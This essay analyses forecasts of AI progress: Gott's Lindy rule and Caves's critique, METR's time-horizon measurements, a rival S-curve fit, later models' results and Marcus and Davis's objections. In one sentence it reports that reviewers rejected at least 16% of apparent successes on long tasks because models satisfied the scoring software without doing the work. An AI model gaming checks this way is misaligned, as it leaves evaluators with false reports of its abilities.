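The general formula follows in the same way. Let x be the fraction of its life that a thing has completed when someone observes it at age t. The remaining life is longer than s whenever x is less than t/(t + s). If x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of this is also t/(t + s). Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, used a 95% range for the remaining life, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For the human species, then estimated to be about 200,000 years old, this gives a total lifespan of between 0.2 million and 8 million years. The joke's forecast happens to fall exactly at the upper end of Gott's range, since 117 months is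 39 times three months.

Gott tested the formula on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day the 1993 paper appeared. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the predicted ranges. One of them, *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765. Gott later reported in *Space Longevity* a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, with one case still undecided.

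### Why knowing the age changes the problem

These tests are less impressive than they look. Caves (2008) points out in *Predicting future duration from present age* that in any large group of things observed at a random moment, about half will be in the first half of their lives, and about 95% will be in the middle 95%. This is true of plays, presidents and pet dogs, but it does not mean that a particular dog of known age has an even chance of living to twice that age.

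Once we know the age, Caves argues, the chance depends on how long things of this kind usually last:

P(lasts s longer | has lasted t) = S(t + s) / S(t),

where S(t) is the share of them that reach age t. This equals t/(t + s) only if S is proportional to 1/t. Of 1,000 trends that reach the age of one year, 500 would have to reach two years, 250 four years and 100 ten years. Statisticians call this pattern a Pareto distribution. It is a claim about trends that could be false, and the random timing of the observation gives no support for it. Alexander assumes it for AI and admits to not knowing what it means in that case.

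Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet that the dog would not reach twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, the bets were worth an expected $3,000 to Gott, but he declined them. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

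People age, as dogs do, and the rule predicts their lifespans badly. It gives a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120, and a month-old infant a 2.5% chance of dying within a day. Gott accepts this limit and says that records of how long other people lived predict human lifespans better. A wedding guest also can't use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there because the marriage is beginning.

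The rule can also overestimate how long something will last. In June 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series for 99 years, so the rule gave them an even chance of waiting at least another 99. Caves calculated that if each of the 30 teams had the same chance every year, the probability of a wait that long would be 3.5%. The Cubs won eight years later, in 2016.

Caves concludes that the rule is the best available guess only when we can't identify any time scale, such as a human lifespan or the length of a player's career. A baby's growth doesn't meet this condition at all, because we know roughly how long children grow, and AI progress meets it only in part. Developers can't keep multiplying their spending for long, so we can identify a time scale for that part of the trend. Aschenbrenner uses this kind of limit to forecast a slowdown after the early 2030s. We can't identify a time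 scale for new algorithms, because nobody knows how many remain to be found. Alexander presents the rule as a default for people who do not trust such detailed forecasts.

### Famous trends and arbitrary start dates

Another objection is that people notice trends near their peak. If interest in a trend that doubles every year is proportional to the trend's size, about three-quarters of the total interest comes in the last two years. If Gott's visitor arrived at a time chosen in proportion to interest, instead of at random, the visitor should expect most trends to end soon.

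But this reasoning has the same fault that Caves found in Gott's. Once we know a trend's age and size, we can't learn anything more from its fame about how long it will last, because a trend about to end attracts no more interest today than one of the same age and size that will last another ten years. Fame would be a bad sign only if it came from something that also helps to end trends, such as a rush of careless investors.

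The choice of start date is a more serious problem. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* discusses how to test the rule on the wheeled huts that once carried bathers to the sea, including how to define the thing whose age we measure and how often to update the prediction. The definition makes a large difference for AI.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
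|---|---|---|
| 2012, first data on better algorithms | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's earlier date | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's main date | 7 years | 22% |
| February 2026, faster fall in OpenAI's loss | 10 months | 71% |

All four rows describe AI progress, so someone who wants a particular answer can choose the row that gives it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by choosing the start date before calculating, and by measuring the age of the trend in the same quantity they are forecasting. Someone extending the recent fall in OpenAI's loss should use ten months, even if AI in general has been improving for much longer.

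Reapplying the rule every year also causes a problem. The median predicted end is always at twice the trend's current age, so it keeps moving later, even in the trend's last year. Fitting a logistic curve to early data tends to produce the opposite error, a predicted slowdown near the present, however long growth continues.

Alexander uses the rule mainly to assign the burden of proof. People who claim that AI will never reach some dangerous level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't use the Lindy rule. Aschenbrenner made a similar demand of anyone who expected progress in algorithms to halt suddenly after a decade.

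The demand is reasonable, but it also applies to confident optimists about AI progress. The rule gives the chance that a trend will last a given number of years, so anyone who uses it also has to estimate how many years AI would take to reach the dangerous level. The seven-year-old trend has a 70% chance of lasting long enough if AI would reach that level in three years at its present rate, and a 26% chance if it would take twenty.

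## The dispute over the length of tasks AI can complete

Many estimates of how soon AI could become dangerous start from one chart, which shows the time horizons of leading AI models since 2019. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The horizon has kept doubling, and people have extended the line to predict when AI will do a month's work unaided. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the same data and argued that growth might already be slowing. Both forecasts can now be checked against later models.

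### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest take up to 30 hours.

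METR hired skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed more than 800 attempts. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean does. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and software marks the results. For each model, the researchers fit the curve

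p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, but it describes how one model does on tasks of different lengths. It says nothing about whether progress over time is S-shaped.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings.

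METR's researchers trust their estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double more than their estimate of any single model's horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it can complete. If the chosen tasks happen to be easy for AI, every horizon is too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic chart, this raises the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

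Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to estimate when a model would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 gave a date of 2027 or even late 2026, but it was based on only seven models. They added that these ranges left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

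### An S-curve that had already turned

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best when it was released. The newest was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Astral Codex Ten criticised this S-curve.

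They also fitted a second model, which splits a horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

The base part represents what a model gains from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning part applies only to models trained to work through a problem at length, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own logistic curve over time. The fit put the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026.

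On this account, base ability was levelling off just as reasoning became the main source of gains, and the two S-curves together looked like one exponential. Progress would then plateau unless developers made another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues said only knowledge of the field could show whether to expect one. They also called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

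They supported the idea with a theorem about a simpler model, in which ability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. Its relative growth rate can only fall, because the same is true of each curve in the product. METR's data suggested that growth had sped up since 2024, so the theorem does not describe what happened. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because of the 1 in its formula.

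### Twenty-seven against 340

The main evidence for the S-curve was its average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The typical miss was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential. This comparison is not decisive, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the raw horizons, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

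| | GPT-2 | GPT-5.1 Codex Max |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 2 seconds | 173 minutes |
| Imaginary prediction | 1 minute | 150 minutes |
| Wrong by a factor of | 30 | 1.15 |
| Squared error in minutes | 0.9 | 529 |
| Squared error in doublings | 24 | 0.04 |

When a curve is fitted on the raw scale, missing the newest model by 15% adds more than 500 times as much to the total error as missing GPT-2 by a factor of 30. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

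On the data then current, METR had measured o3 at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 109 minutes. The S-curve's fitted inflection point falls between them, at about 100 minutes, so its ceiling is twice that, or roughly 200 minutes. A logistic curve with this ceiling and inflection date that also passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, in February 2025, gives GPT-2 a horizon of about seven millionths of a second. The true figure was two seconds. Though huge in proportion, this error is only about two seconds on the raw scale, so it adds almost nothing to the total error.

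The second model gives another reason to distrust the scores, which depend heavily on what each curve was fitted to. Ge and colleagues tried a version in which both parts grow exponentially, and its error was 2,875. But if the reasoning part shrinks towards zero, that version becomes a plain exponential, which can have an error of 340. It did far worse because they fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks but scored it on the horizons.

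The S-curve also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the same 15 points they had used to fit them. They acknowledge this, and also that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. A fair test needed AI models that neither side had seen.

### What later models did

Some of that evidence already existed when the paper came out. METR had published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and revised it the next month in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks to 228.

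| Model | METR's estimate dates from | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025, revised January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, revised March | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | too long to measure reliably |
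| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, with new tasks | about a working week | – |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 was well above the S-curve's ceiling, though its range still included 200 minutes. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, about two weeks after Ge and colleagues posted their paper, and its whole range was above the ceiling. Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the Opus 4.6 point seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential progress, even allowing for noise.

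The two-part model held up slightly longer. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when both were at roughly five hours, and then began to level off. Because reasoning was already past its inflection point, the projection could at most about double after that if base ability had nearly stopped growing. Mythos Preview was above 10 hours two months before the curves were due to separate.

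One assumption behind the plateau also failed. Pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, much as Ge and colleagues supposed, but it picked up again in February 2026, the month of their paper. Their model could not represent a technology that levels off and then recovers.

METR's original long-run line was also wrong, but it was too low. It passes through about seven hours in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in *The Information*, that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks about a working week long. At 40 hours, that is nearly six times the forecast, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

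Forecasters who knew the data well were also too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts forecasting in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, considered the forecast much too conservative.

### Models that outgrow the tasks

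The newest time horizons are the least certain, because the best models complete most of the tasks that METR has. In the January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of the range for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, a difference of more than three doublings.

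METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much the analyst's choices affect the estimates. If Opus 4.6 had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it would have performed better than it actually did, yet its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did so well on a handful of them.

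The task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably ranked that way partly because someone overestimated their length, which makes the best models look more capable than they are. One method of correcting for this would cut the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut as large as 60% or no cut at all.

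Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had satisfied the scoring software without doing the work properly.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line and therefore the doubling time. This could happen if METR's strongest professionals had attempted the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

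In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who announced the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, also warned that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult.

### The doubling time depends on the measure

METR's published doubling times have become shorter, partly because models improved faster and partly because the tasks and the period changed.

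| Data | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4 times |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17 times |
| METR's fit in October 2026, models since 2023 | 129 days | 104–158 | 7.1 times |
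| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | – | 10 times |

The second and third rows cover the same period and mostly the same models. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Another set of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified, gave a doubling time of about 70 days, while METR's own tasks gave 143 days for the models of 2024. The likely reason, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that SWE-bench's estimates of how long humans need were too low for the easiest problems, which made weak models look weaker and growth look faster.

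Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look faster than it was in 2023 and 2024, when models' horizons were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. It cannot explain the fast growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the finding that horizons have grown exponentially.

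The same results can look exponential or linear depending on the units. In METR's formula, a model's chance of success depends on the logarithm of its horizon, so a steady doubling in hours adds a fixed amount of ability each month on the logarithmic scale. If METR instead reported the share of its tasks that each model completes, the curve would have to flatten as it approached 100%, however fast models were improving.

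Growth might still slow for a known reason. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of developers' spending on computing. The November figure shows no such slowdown, although a line fitted to several years of models would take a while to show one.

### The objections of Marcus and Davis

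Critics have mostly questioned what the horizon means. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but call the vertical axis arbitrary. For example, the time people need to count words depends almost entirely on the length of the text. They argue that GPT-4's horizon could be 30 seconds with one reasonable mixture of counting and question-answering tasks and 20 minutes with another. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

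Marcus and Davis are right about the level of the horizon, as the changes to METR's tasks confirm. Kwa and colleagues accept that a horizon always depends on the type of task and on the people METR compares the models with. Marcus and Davis also say that a graph with such an axis cannot support predictions. But horizons on similar tasks kept doubling, and faster than the line predicted, so the graph did support a prediction about horizons, though it cannot show which particular jobs a model will be able to do.

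Marcus's main complaint in his May 2026 article is about the success rate. People had worried that Mythos Preview was so capable it had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that it had reached the top of the scale only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. Kwa and colleagues had found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, METR's formula gives the following for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

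| Success rate | Task length | Delay behind the 50% horizon, if it doubles every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | – |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 10 months |
| 95% | about 30 minutes | 21 months |
| 99% | about 5 minutes | 2.7 years |

The last two rows apply the formula beyond what METR can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. METR answers the complaint by noting that the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate, so it expects higher success rates to follow the same trend later. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) made the same point, using the original doubling time to estimate that if models can do a task half the time now, they should do it 80% of the time about 14 months later. A company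 that needs 99% reliability may therefore wait years to use an ability that already appears on the chart.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

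Marcus and Davis also object that METR tested only software work and that people on social media applied the graph to all thinking. METR agrees that the horizon mainly covers software. It later studied other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

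### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and software can mark the results. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to state. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy ones. On real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as their horizons predicted based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted based on the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a newcomer can do in a day than to what an experienced employee can.

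Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger. Naam compares projections of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. The projection for September 2026 is a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

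Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, not from a METR measurement. The companies' figures may also include requests that nobody could fulfil, and if more than a fifth of requests were like that, no model could reach 80%. A constant gap would not change the doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections. If that continues, progress on tidy tasks will be a poor guide to progress at work, but the record covers only four months.

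In its November update, METR found that models were similarly weak at work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Marcus's suggestion that AI has advanced fastest where software can check the answers.

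### Marcus's forecast for the Remote Labor Index

In May, Marcus also predicted, as a "strong intuition", that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. This test gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%.

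*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These models all came later, so they don't test Marcus's prediction directly. But if strong autumn models scored only about 21%, he may well have been right about a spring model. His figure was still a poor guide to later progress, since the best score was twice his upper limit within six months.

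The index also supports his point that a model's time horizon can be a very misleading measure of what it can do in paid work. GPT-6 Astra could complete METR's week-long tasks about half the time, yet it failed at nearly four-fifths of the freelance projects.

The best score on the index has doubled four times in 13 months, slightly faster than the time horizon has grown. That trend cannot last, because the score is already 41.3% and can double less than one and a half more times before every project succeeds. If the score flattened near 100%, a forecaster could tell that the test had become too easy, but not whether AI progress was slowing.

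### Doublings observed and doublings needed

Marcus applied the baby argument to METR's graph because he saw people assuming the doublings would go on indefinitely. The increase in task length from GPT-2's two seconds to a working week is a factor of 72,000, or about 16 doublings in under eight years, whereas the parent in the joke had seen only one doubling.

| Horizon to reach | Further doublings from 40 hours | Time needed at 3.6 months each |
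|---|---|---|
| A working month, 167 hours | 2.1 | 7 months |
| A working year, 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 months |
| Five working years | 8.0 | 2.4 years |
| 580 times the age of the universe | 51 | 15 years |

The last row, which comes from a joke that Marcus quotes, requires three times as many doublings as anyone has observed, so the comparison with the baby is fair there. The other rows require at most half as many doublings as METR has already recorded. The newsletter Understanding AI forecast month-long tasks in 2028 by assuming that task length would double every six or seven months, and that forecast now looks slow.

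Naam says that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks in 2027 that would take people years. To reach even one working year by the end of 2027, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 2.3 months, much faster than it does now. Extending the straight line on METR's chart does not support that, so forecasters need a reason to expect growth to speed up.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather keep its automated AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. They expect this because AI already speeds up AI research. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were anywhere between 1.3 and 3.
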